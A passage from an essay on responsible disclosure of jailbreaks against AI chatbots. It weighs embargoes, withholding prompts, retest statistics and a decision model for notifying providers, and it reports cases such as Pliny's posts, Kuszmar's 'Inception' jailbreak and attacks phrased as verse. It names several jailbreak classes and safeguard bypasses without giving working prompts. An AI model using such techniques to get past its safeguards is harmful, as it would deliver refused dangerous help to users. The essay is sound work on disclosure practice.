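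Two maintainers accepted that AI had changed the situation but still saw some value in coordination. Dahlman argued that abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without getting fixes in place. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

### No available fix, or a provider that punishes reporters

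Notifying the provider achieves little if the provider cannot fix the problem, and it may expose the researcher to retaliation. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addresses both concerns in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026. The policy divides flaws into security vulnerabilities, which Transluce generally reports to developers before publication, and behavioural flaws, which it handles case by case.

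A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. This covers ordinary cybersecurity flaws and what Transluce calls a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, namely those connected with high-priority dangers, such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or broad enough to serve such purposes, such as universal jailbreaks.

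For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer before it publishes. It may extend this period by mutual agreement if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. If it believes the flaw may also affect other systems, it may notify their developers and the platforms that host them. Transluce treats 60 days as the usual maximum, whereas Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers allow 60 to 90 days before publishing.

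Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users), manipulation, deception, hate speech and poor handling of users' mental health. When deciding whether to give notice, Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the provider is likely to fix it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm public safety. Publication may be better if it helps people choose safer products and gives malicious actors no meaningful help.

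The policy also lists exceptions to these practices:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody could patch the flaw, as with released weights. It may give developers more detail than the public.
- It may keep back some examples, such as part of a set of attack prompts, so that it can later test whether a fix works.
- It may give no advance notice to developers and providers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test and report in good faith. The same applies to those with a pattern of retaliating against researchers or evaluators.
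- Confidentiality agreements may prevent it from following the policy, in which case it will try to keep to the policy's spirit.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

Publishing behavioural flaws without notice makes sense because the people at risk are often the users. If a chatbot encourages a lonely person's delusions, no attacker is involved, and a public warning may lead that person's family to intervene, so an embargo would delay that help. With a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker, so the same reasoning usually favours telling the provider first.

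Transluce's policy is harder to apply to jailbreaks with no known fix. It names universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition also requires a specific and feasible fix, and people disagree about whether most jailbreaks have one. A researcher who wanted to avoid giving notice could exploit this by deciding that no fix exists. Outsiders are badly placed to judge that, because they may know that retraining would be too expensive but not whether the provider could add a filter, restrict a setting or watch for accounts that use the attack. The provider can answer these questions only after it receives the report.

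Even if the provider has no fix, researchers lose little by telling it. They may reasonably shorten the embargo, since there is no patch to wait for. They also have a stronger reason to leave out the working prompts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), for instance, reports contacting affected providers and withholding high-risk details from the public.

The exception for hostile providers is easier to accept. A pattern of retaliation is good evidence that a report would be risky, but the other ground, the lack of a safe harbour policy, may show only that a company is small or disorganised. Transluce says that it "may" skip notice in these cases, so it can still notify the provider, and a researcher who has a serious jailbreak and sees no sign of hostility probably should.

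Retaliation by one provider does not justify failing to notify the others. If one of the four companies in the invented case had sued researchers, the authors could leave it out and still write to the other three. They might also reach the hostile company anonymously or through a coordinator. A provider that fails to answer has not retaliated. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* describes two reports to Anthropic's user-safety address that brought no meaningful feedback, while OpenAI replied within days. The researchers could not have known how either company would respond before they wrote.

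### How much the public gains from a quick paper

The case for skipping notice also depends on what the public gains from early publication. Some people in the field doubt that most jailbreak papers contribute much. The critic who complained of whack-a-mole between jailbreaks and patches compares these papers to work on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, because researchers compete for slightly higher success rates without learning much about why safeguards fail. The critic adds that researchers still test defences with one of the original automated attacks and have little use for its slightly better successors.

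On this view, a jailbreak paper should break a defence that its makers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of system. Some of the critic's colleagues replied that incremental work also trains people and builds knowledge that may lead to something better. The critic largely agrees, but would still prefer them to work on more promising problems.

The novelty defence is weak because researchers have no good reason to avoid emailing the provider first, whether or not the attack is new. If it is a small variation on a known attack, the public loses little by waiting a few weeks for the paper. If it exposes a new weakness, the paper is more valuable, but the provider is also less likely to know about the weakness already.

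There is a strong case for publishing some papers quickly. A company may have told customers or regulators, who may be making decisions based on that claim, that its model is safe for a purpose when it is not. A researcher who can show this should not wait months for the company's convenience. But the researcher can usually publish the warning without the prompts and send the prompts to the company a few days earlier. Other papers are useful mainly for their methods. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, released a framework for evaluating models while withholding the prompts that succeeded, and a short delay would have done very little harm to the framework's users.

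### What each argument excuses

The authors in the invented case could say that someone else might find their attack, or that they know of no fix. Either would be a reason to publish soon after notifying the four providers, but neither explains why they have not notified them. The arguments that can excuse giving no notice depend on facts that a researcher has to establish first.

| Argument | When it excuses skipping notice | When it excuses only a short embargo |
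|---|---|---|
| The attack is already known | The same working prompt is public, and the provider has good reason to know it works on the current model | Only the general technique is public |
| It does not reach deployed models | Repeated tests on the main deployed services fail | Never: if the tests are too few, the researcher should run more or send a report |
| Publication is the disclosure | The flaw is in a widely shared design, and the researcher can identify nobody able to act on a private report | The researcher can contact the main developers, but many other people also need the information |
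| Others will find it anyway | Never by itself | Independent discovery is likely within weeks |
| No specific fix exists | The flaw is behavioural, and publication protects users without helping attackers | The flaw is a jailbreak that attackers could use |
| The provider punishes reporters | There is good evidence of retaliation, and no safe way to report through someone else; this covers that provider only | An intermediary can deliver the report, but a long negotiation would expose the researcher |

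## The case for publishing the finding and withholding the attack

The main argument for limited publication is that the people who benefit from a quick jailbreak paper mostly need its finding. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a regulator checking a company's claims, wants to know that the safeguards fail but has no use for the prompt that makes them fail.

### What a jailbreak paper can release

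Authors who choose limited publication have to decide separately about several kinds of information.

| What the paper releases | Who needs it | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a weakness exists | The public, customers and regulators | A reason to look for it |
| Success rates by model | Customers comparing products, and defenders deciding what to fix first | Knowledge of which model to attack |
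| The general class of method | Providers that nobody notified, and researchers working on defences | Anything from almost nothing to most of the attack |
| Working prompts | Affected providers, reviewers and people reproducing the work | The attack itself |
| Harmful outputs | Affected providers, and a few experts who can judge how dangerous the answers are | The refused help, without having to run the attack |

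The case for publication is weakest for harmful outputs. Authors sometimes print them to prove that an attack worked, but most readers can't tell whether, say, a chemical procedure is correct. Published outputs also stay dangerous after the provider patches the model, because the patch doesn't remove them from the paper.

Publishing success rates and model names does more good than harm in most cases. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreak reports, publishes short entries of this kind. One entry (0DIN, 2026) names eight affected models from five companies, rates the severity as low, and gives the dates of disclosure (15 July 2025) and publication (27 July 2026). Customers can learn whether a product was affected and how long the embargo lasted. The entry also gives people who want to misuse the models a list to try, but the companies may have replaced some of them during that year.

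Whether to disclose the class of method is harder to judge. Newspapers have already explained many classes to general readers, and Kumari describes several, including role-play, coded language and a gradual approach over many messages. A misuser learns little from a paper that places its attack in one of these classes, but may learn a great deal from one that reveals a new class.

### Public and restricted material in *Unvalidated Trust*

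In *Unvalidated Trust*, the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz studies 41 patterns of weakness in systems built on language models. He divides his material into a public set and a restricted set. The public set contains the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what he removed. The restricted set contains the full transcripts. Schwarz shares it confidentially with peer reviewers, and with affected providers so that they can fix the weakness and later check that the fix still holds. Neither group may pass it on.

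Some of the models' answers resembled working code for harmful purposes. In the public version, Schwarz replaces details such as system commands, file locations and password locations with placeholders but keeps the steps in order, so readers can see how far the models went. A competent programmer could probably fill in some of the gaps, so the placeholders protect mainly against people with little skill.

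Under this arrangement, the public has to trust an archive it can't see. Schwarz could alter the transcripts after a critic questioned them, or give reviewers one version and providers another. He therefore offers reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of the archive without revealing them.

A simple commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The researcher puts the archive *A* into one file, chooses a long random number *r*, and computes

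*c* = *h*(*r* ‖ *A*),

where *h* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined together. The researcher hands out *c* and keeps *r* and *A* private. An auditor who later receives *r* and *A* repeats the calculation and compares the result with *c*. If a single character of the archive has changed, the strings will almost certainly differ. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second archive that gives the same *c*, so the researcher cannot swap the files unnoticed. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that the archive held one short prompt could hash likely prompts until one matched.

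A commitment proves only that the archive has not changed since the researcher handed out *c*. The transcripts could have been false or incomplete from the start. In the invented case, a commitment made in May could not prove that the records were unchanged since March. The method is most useful when researchers commit as soon as the experiments end and print *c* in the paper, so that anyone can check the archive if it later becomes safe to release.

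0DIN also restricts its most dangerous material, but it sells access. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Psych-Phil DT + Compaction" Technique* includes a short public description of the method, but only customers get the full prompts and variants. *Public Disclosures* lists 61 public entries and 601 hidden ones, and advertises "hundreds of days of early access" for customers. A business that runs a chatbot could use that time to defend itself. But 0DIN earns more when the prompts stay secret longer, and an affected company that doesn't subscribe gets no benefit from the sale. Schwarz's rule is better because it gives access to the people who can check the work or fix the weakness.

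### Pliny the Liberator's disclosure period

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually publishes his jailbreaks immediately. In August 2025 he posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models on X. Dataconomy (2025) notes that he did not submit it privately, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models. Private notice might have achieved little, since OpenAI had released the models' weights.

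In July 2026 Pliny announced that he was withholding a technique for a disclosure period to avoid bans on models. There was a precedent from June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users to comply.

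He worries that a ban would hurt ordinary users even if nobody ever misused the attack, whereas most researchers who withhold a jailbreak worry about the people an attacker might hurt. Both concerns favour withholding the attack here, but someone who cares only about bans could publish a dangerous jailbreak of a model that no government is likely to restrict.

Pliny's announcement is evidence that even someone who usually publishes full details can see a reason to wait. It does not show that any provider received the technique or fixed the weakness. Delaying publication protects people only if providers have the details in the meantime; otherwise it just postpones the danger.

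### Results that nobody can reproduce

Critics of withholding say that science depends on checking results, and that readers who can't run an attack have to take the authors' word for it. The field's standards also push authors towards full release. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of 50 papers on one family of attacks and defences, assessed papers with an eight-question quality checklist that included whether the authors released code or another reproducible artefact. An author who withholds the attack for good reasons would do worse on that question than one who carelessly publishes everything.

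One reply is that other people can check the claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, told Anthropic and OpenAI about an automated attack before publishing a description of it. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* withholds the attack strings, the code and some details of the method, but both companies confirmed specific claims about how the attack compared with earlier ones. Their confirmation is fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguards.

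Publishing the prompts would also do less to help readers verify the finding than critics suppose. If the attack later fails on a hosted model, readers can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the provider has changed the model. A preserved transcript, with a commitment made at the time, may be better evidence of the original result than rerunning the prompts months later.

Authors can publish much of the evidence without the prompts. Schwarz ran 50 or 100 trials per model in each experiment and reports the counts with a margin of error. The margin matters because even 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of about 93 per cent. Other researchers can also apply his scoring rules to their own prompts.

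The objection is still partly right. Schwarz says that people other than reviewers and affected providers do not automatically get access to the transcripts, so an outside sceptic, who has the strongest motive to look for mistakes, may never see them. Authors who withhold an attack should be willing to show it to a qualified critic they did not choose. For a serious jailbreak, withholding the attack is justified even though checking is slower and fewer people can do it.

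### Descriptions that give the attack away

Withholding a prompt is pointless if readers can write their own from the paper. The systems described in *Jailbreak Foundry* make this more likely because they turn published papers into working code.

Some descriptions of a jailbreak reveal much more than others. UK AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce its attack, even with the institute's help, so withholding the code and strings adds a real obstacle. By contrast, The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse. Anyone who reads that sentence knows most of the method, so leaving the poems out of the paper only means that a misuser has to write one.

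Describing the method more vaguely may help. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the Italian researchers, says that poetry is only one of many styles that work, so the paper could have referred to style changes in general. But a provider that had not been notified would then have learned less about what to test. When knowing the kind of method is almost enough to carry out the attack, authors should first publish only that the weakness exists and how often the attack succeeds, then describe the kind of method after the affected providers have had time to respond.

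Authors are bad judges of how much they have revealed, because they already know the attack. They could give the draft to a competent colleague who has not seen the attack and ask how long it takes to rebuild. If it takes an afternoon, the paper is close to full disclosure, whatever it leaves out.

### Secrecy that protects providers from criticism

A company may find it easy to ignore a weakness that the public cannot see. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company does not answer his emails. The Indian Express describes a loophole that remained open weeks after the security firm LayerX reported it to Anthropic. On this view, withholding the attack removes the pressure that made full disclosure effective in software.

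But these complaints show that critics can embarrass a company without publishing an attack. They need to give the company's name, the date of the report, what the model would do and whether it still does it, all of which limited publication allows.

The harder problem is that a company can deny the claim. When Pliny posted an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. VPNCentral explains that getting a model past a refusal is different from defeating the separate filter that blocks the most dangerous requests. A success rate does not settle the dispute, so a paper that withholds the attack should state which safeguard failed and what kind of help the model then gave. An independent expert with access to the restricted outputs could confirm that account.

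Too much secrecy can also be unfair to the provider. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that the government's letter about Fable 5 gave no specific details and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Outsiders had no way to judge whether the ban was justified. Kate Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, later outlined the method. According to Willison (2026), it involved asking the model to fix faulty code, then manually turning the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Willison and Moussouris consider it absurd to treat this as a dangerous jailbreak, since coding models are meant to fix bugs. Readers could assess that argument from the outline, without the full prompts.

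### Whether withholding replaces notice

Two recent iPhone cases show researchers combining notice and withholding in different ways. In June 2026 the firm Paradigm Shift published complete working code for a flaw in two generations of iPhone chips. Apple can never patch the flaw because it is in the hardware. Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026) reports that the firm had told Apple beforehand and worked with it on the publication. In October the firm Calif demonstrated an attack on a newer iPhone at a conference but published no technical details, which gave Apple time to protect its customers. Apple fixed most of the flaws ten days later and credited Calif with finding them, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026).

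Limited publication reduces the harm that a paper causes by spreading an attack, but only the provider can stop people who already have the attack or find it later. The Indian Express reports that some jailbreakers hoard their methods so that companies won't block them. 0DIN says it already held eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 when a different one made headlines. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible that several people hold working attacks on a popular model at any time.

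Withholding the prompts makes notifying the provider more important in one respect. Under full disclosure, a provider that reads the paper can test the prompts. If the prompts are withheld and the provider isn't notified, its engineers learn that their safeguards fail but not how, and have to rebuild the attack or write to the authors and wait. Schwarz avoided this by contacting affected providers as well as restricting the transcripts. A researcher from the MATS training programme likewise withheld a universal jailbreak prompt from publication after months of reporting it to providers, and Transluce's exception for hazardous information lets it tell developers more than it tells the public.

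Withholding the attack can make up for not notifying providers only when the attack is minor or the authors have good grounds to think it affects no deployed model. Neither is established in the invented case. The authors could still remove the prompts from their paper, which would make publication much safer. But if they did only that, they would also be withholding the attack from the four companies they know were exposed to it.

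## What follows from not knowing whether the attack is patched

In the invented case, the authors told their reviewer that they did not know whether the attack still worked. The answer was honest, but they didn't know partly because they hadn't checked. They still had the prompts, and nobody had stopped them from running the attack again between March and May. Whether their ignorance excuses them depends on how easily they could have checked, but what they should do now depends on how likely the attack is to work and how much harm it could cause.

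### Whether the authors could have found out

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the concentration was dangerous because he hadn't read the latest issue of his medical journal, which explained the danger. Smith separates the harmful act from the earlier failure that left him ignorant. It is hard to say whether he deserves blame for the blindness or only for neglecting his reading, since another doctor could neglect the same issue and never treat such a baby. On either view, he can't defend himself just by saying he didn't know.

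The authors' earlier failure was submitting the paper without rerunning the attack. Sixty attempts on each of the four services come to 240 prompts, which a script could probably send in an afternoon. They had already run a larger test of this kind in March.

Authors who say they gave no notice because they did not know whether the attack had been patched could have asked the providers. Asking would have been one of the easiest ways to find out, and it would also have been a form of notice, because the email would have had to describe the attack.

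Some researchers cannot test whether the attack has been patched. The provider may have withdrawn the model or closed their accounts after the original tests, or a university ethics board may have approved only one round of experiments. They can still ask the provider, and if it doesn't answer, they are no longer at fault for not knowing.

Gideon Rosen (2004) argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, and that this blame must trace back to an occasion when they knowingly did wrong. On this view, a group that never thought of retesting may be blameless. The survey by Lent and colleagues gives that excuse some support. None of its 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure, so a doctoral student who had read only papers like these might not realise that anyone expected it.

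That defence stopped working when the reviewer asked whether the attack had been patched. The authors now know that they don't know, and they know how to find out. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero replies to arguments like Rosen's. He holds that someone who knows she can't tell whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of great moral importance compels her to. Publishing a jailbreak is much less serious than killing, and the authors are unsure about a fact rather than about moral status. But the reasoning applies here too. People who know they are ignorant can no longer use their ignorance as an excuse for taking the risk, and need a reason that justifies it.

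Good luck would not clear the authors either. W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thinks the man would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to be confident. If all four providers happened to replace their models in April, publication in June might harm nobody, but the authors would still have risked other people's safety when they could have checked in an afternoon whether the attack still worked.

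### What a retest shows

If a retest gets even one clear answer that the provider trained the model to refuse, the attack still works at some rate and the provider is still exposed. A failed retest is harder to interpret, because the attack may work only some of the time.

As before, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, where *s* is the true success rate. The 95 per cent upper bound on *s* is the highest success rate at which so many failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time. To find it, set

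(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05, so that *n* ln(1 − *s*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *s* is small, ln(1 − *s*) is close to −*s*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 60 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Failures in the retest, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance, at that bound, that an attacker succeeds within 20 tries |
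|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 88% |
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Twenty tries is not many. Kumari reports that a gradual technique identified by Microsoft could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, so 20 tries with it would take fewer than 200 exchanges. To bring the attacker's chance of success at the bound down to 5 per cent, researchers need nearly 60 failures for every try they expect the attacker to make, or about 1,200 for 20 tries.

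These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may well be zero. After 60 failures, someone who initially thought every success rate equally likely would put the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 in 62, or 1.6 per cent. The upper bound is more useful for a dangerous attack, where wrongly believing that the provider has fixed it could lead to harm, while the lower figure may be good enough for an attack that only makes a chatbot swear.

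A much smaller retest can show that something has changed. If the attack worked on 70 per cent of attempts in March, it would fail three times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time on an unchanged service. Three failures would therefore be good evidence that the provider had changed something, but not that the attack had stopped working.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which can easily be false. A provider may notice the early attempts and restrict the account, and every later attempt then fails for a reason that wouldn't affect someone else with a new account. If the model is set to give the same answer to the same input each time, sixty runs provide little more evidence than one.

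Anyone retesting the jailbreak also has to decide what counts as a success. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes a test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a new filter on Claude. None of them got Claude to answer more than five of ten forbidden questions. A retest that required all ten answers would have recorded only failures, even if a participant had obtained five dangerous answers.

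In Anthropic's own test of this filter, 4.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, which is close to the 5 per cent that 60 failures cannot rule out. But that figure is an average over 10,000 prompts, so it could mean that about 440 of them work every time, and an attacker who has one of those needs only one try. A retest should therefore concentrate on the prompts that worked best in March, because an average over weak and strong prompts can be low even if one of them still works reliably.

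### Why a good retest goes out of date

Even a large retest covers only one service over a short period. OpenAI, for example, fixed a flaw in ChatGPT on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Such a change may block an attack, and a later change may let it through again. Researchers who retest in May and publish in September will know only the patch status for May, so the retest shortly before publication matters most.

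An attack may still work months after it becomes known, though researchers sometimes assume otherwise. Futurism reports that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak technique known for more than seven months still worked on many leading chatbots. They may have picked a technique they expected to work, so this doesn't tell us how long a typical jailbreak lasts. But providers had seven months to learn of that technique from public sources. In the invented case, the providers have had two months and no report, so there is little reason to assume they have patched the attack.

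Researchers also have to choose which channel to test. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested consumer products directly because it expected them to have stronger protection than the models alone. All the platforms it tested could still be jailbroken. To find out whether a provider has patched the original weakness, the authors should test the channel they used in March. To find out whether the public is still exposed, they also need to test the products that most people use.

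A retest that spreads its attempts over several versions of a prompt is better evidence than one that repeats a single version. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that closing one loophole has tended to open another, and repeating the original prompt will not reveal the new one. Suppose a patch always stops the original but lets through one reworded version in five. Sixty runs of the original will all fail, but ten reworded versions have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one that works.

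The invented case involves four services, so the authors can be less sure that the attack is fully patched than they could be with one. If each provider has an 80 per cent chance of having blocked the attack, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four have blocked it is only 41 per cent. An attacker who can choose among the services needs only one that is still vulnerable.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

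Authors who don't want to rerun the attack could rely on the provider's word that it has been patched, but a dispute between a researcher and Anthropic in late 2026 shows why that may not be enough.

In July 2026 IEEE Spectrum published *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article on jailbreaks found by the researcher David Kuszmar. The jailbreaks worked on nearly all major language models, according to a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, and Kuszmar called for companies to slow deployment and be more open. iGuRu.gr counts seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

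A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, he tried one of them again, a jailbreak called Inception. He says exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude, and that even the most basic blocklist should have caught them. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), so he must have run the test in mid-November.

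Part of this history has independent support. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with reporting Inception, though it lists Anthropic's status as "Unknown" because the company had not provided a statement. The November result is less well supported because it is Kuszmar's own and iGuRu.gr published it under the byline "newsbot". He complains that Anthropic did not answer his reports, so his account does not include the company's explanation of what it meant by "resolved".

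The word could mean several things. Anthropic may have blocked the attack and then lost the protection when it released a new model. It may have blocked the attack in one product but not in the one Kuszmar used in November. Staff may have closed the report without changing the model, because they judged the danger low or because another team had taken it over. If Kuszmar really used identical prompts, the usual explanation for a failed patch, that the company blocked the exact wording and missed a variation, does not fit.

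Kuszmar's claim that the attack works needs less statistical support than a claim that it had stopped working. One real success shows that the attack works at least sometimes, but not how often. A single success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as half of one per cent. His case would be much stronger if he published the number of attempts, the product and the date, none of which would help an attacker.

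A provider's assurance that an attack is patched should lower a researcher's estimate of the chance that the attack still works, but not to zero. The assurance deserves more weight if the provider explains what it changed, in which products and when. The researcher can ask for those details in one more email and check the answer with a retest.

### Whether waiting is worth it

Authors often have to decide before they know whether the jailbreak has been patched. Frank Jackson (1991) discusses a similar choice in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first would relieve it without curing it completely. Of the other two, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others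 would do better.

If the provider has already patched the attack, waiting to publish achieves nothing, and the authors would have done better to publish at once. They may still be right to wait, because they have to judge their options by what they know at the time.

The earlier test for notice used a single probability that a report would help. A simple model splits it into *p*, the chance that the attack still works, and *f*, the chance that, if it does, notifying the provider leads to a patch during the embargo. *H* is the harm of publishing a working attack, and *D* is the harm of delay.

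If the authors publish immediately, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If they notify the provider and wait, the harm occurs only when the attack still works and no patch arrives, so the expected total is *p* × (1 − *f*) × *H* + *D*. Waiting is better when it has the lower total, which simplifies to

*p* × *f* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *f* is 0.4, *H* is 100 units of harm and *D* is 5 units. Waiting is then worthwhile when *p* is greater than 5 / (0.4 × 100), or 0.125. At *p* = 0.5, the expected harm is 50 units from publishing immediately and 35 from waiting. At *p* = 0.1, it is 10 units from publishing immediately and 11 from waiting, so the authors should publish immediately.

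With these numbers, a one in eight chance that the attack still works is enough reason not to publish without telling the provider. People who say "we don't know whether it still works" and publish anyway are acting as if *p* were below that threshold, and they should give readers some evidence for it. If an attack worked on four services two months ago and nobody has reported it, *p* is almost certainly above the threshold.

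A retest can provide the evidence. Suppose *p* is 0.5 before the retest, and the provider has either left the attack working on 30 per cent of attempts or stopped it completely. Six failures in a row bring *p* below 0.125. If the provider may instead have partially patched the attack, so that it still works on 5 per cent of attempts, it takes 38 failures in a row to bring *p* below 0.125. A few failures can therefore justify publication only if the authors have reason to rule out a partial patch.

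Retesting also benefits authors who are in a hurry. At *p* = 0.3, they ought to wait, at a loss of 5 units, but there is a 70 per cent chance that the wait is pointless. A perfectly reliable retest would spare them the wait in those cases, reducing their expected loss by 3.5 units. The more a delay would hurt them, the more reason they have to spend an afternoon retesting.

Nobody knows *H*. The Frontier Model Forum's framework could help authors rank cyber jailbreaks by severity, but it doesn't measure severity in units that can be compared with the harm from delaying a paper. Still, the decision is often the same across a wide range of values of *H*. With *f* at 0.4 and *p* at 0.5, waiting is better for any *H* above 25, so the authors need to know only that a working attack would do more than five times as much harm as the delay.

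*D* is easier to overstate. It should give little weight to the authors' careers, but it should include the loss to a hospital that buys an unsafe chatbot because the warning came late. While the invented paper is under review, *D* is close to zero. If *D* is 0.5, the threshold falls to just over 1 per cent.

Some people will also think that a benefit to readers doesn't cancel an equal harm to strangers, because the strangers never agreed to the risk. They can still use the model by giving *H* more weight. Doubling *H* halves the threshold, from 0.125 to 0.0625.

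### When a patch is unlikely

The case for waiting depends on *f*. If the provider is very unlikely to patch the attack during the embargo, waiting protects almost nobody, however sure the authors are that the attack works. The table assumes *D* is 5 and gives the lowest *p* at which waiting breaks even.

| Chance that notice brings a patch during the embargo (*f*) | Threshold for *p* when *H* = 100 | Threshold for *p* when *H* = 1,000 |
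|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | Waiting is never worthwhile | 0.25 |
| 0 | Waiting is never worthwhile | Waiting is never worthwhile |

Even a small chance of a patch can justify waiting if the attack is very harmful, but no amount of harm can justify waiting when that chance, *f*, is zero, as it is for copies of a released model that people have already downloaded. *f* may also be very low when a patch would damage something useful. Willison quotes the argument that the company could not remove the capability behind the prompts in the Fable 5 dispute without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

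Authors who think that *f* is near zero should check what evidence they have. A researcher who assumes that a company would do nothing, without ever having written to it, is guessing, as is one who assumes that an attack no longer works without retesting it. Even if notice rarely leads to a patch, that would not show that a particular provider will ignore a particular report.

Sending the report also helps the authors estimate *f*. Suppose half of all providers act on reports, succeed eight times in ten, and always reply within two weeks, while the other half never do anything. Before the authors write, *f* is 0.4. A reply raises it to 0.8 and lowers the threshold for waiting to 0.0625. Two weeks of silence lower it to zero, so the authors have no reason to keep waiting for a patch. Real providers are less predictable, and some fix a problem without replying. But authors who start with a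 short wait and extend it if the provider responds avoid most of the delay that a company that does nothing would cause.

### Separate reasons for notice, waiting and withholding

A low *f* is a reason to publish without waiting, but not to keep the attack from the provider or print the prompts. Authors can do any of these three things without the others, and each has its own drawbacks.

Notifying the provider takes an hour or two. A patch would also stop people who already have the attack, a benefit the model leaves out because *H* covers only the harm that publication causes. Notice is therefore worth sending even when *p* is far too low to justify an embargo.

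Withholding the prompts reduces the harm without any action by the provider, so *f* does not affect the calculation. Let *w* be the share of *H* that withholding prevents, and *W* the value of the prompts to honest readers. Withholding is worthwhile when *p* × *w* × *H* is greater than *W*. If withholding prevents 70 per cent of the harm and the prompts are worth 7 units to honest readers, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1.

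Withholding the prompts also makes waiting less valuable, because it leaves less harm for a patch to prevent. If *p* = 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is 30 from publishing everything immediately and 23 from publishing everything after an embargo. Without the prompts, it is 16 from publishing immediately and 17.4 after an embargo, so the best choice in this example is to leave out the prompts and not wait. If *H* were 1,000, the best choice would be to withhold the prompts and wait, since even the remaining 30 per cent of the harm would be large.

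The result depends on *w*, which authors tend to overestimate. If a reader can learn the attack from one sentence, withholding the prompts may prevent 10 per cent of the harm instead of 70, and withholding them is then no longer justified at *p* = 0.3. Waiting becomes the better protection again, provided that the company can use the time.

In the invented case, the authors can send the four reports today and run the retest while the paper is under review. If the attack works anywhere, they will have a current example for that provider. If it fails everywhere, the providers can tell them whether a change stopped the attack or the retest was unlucky. The authors will then have far better estimates of *p* and *f* before they have to decide whether to delay the paper.

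## Whether notice leads to a fix

The duty to notify providers is weaker if they ignore reports. In the earlier model, *f* is the chance that notice leads to a patch during the embargo if the attack still works. Nobody outside the companies can look up *f*, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly providers respond. Authors have to estimate it from the companies' published terms and the few accounts of what happened to a report.

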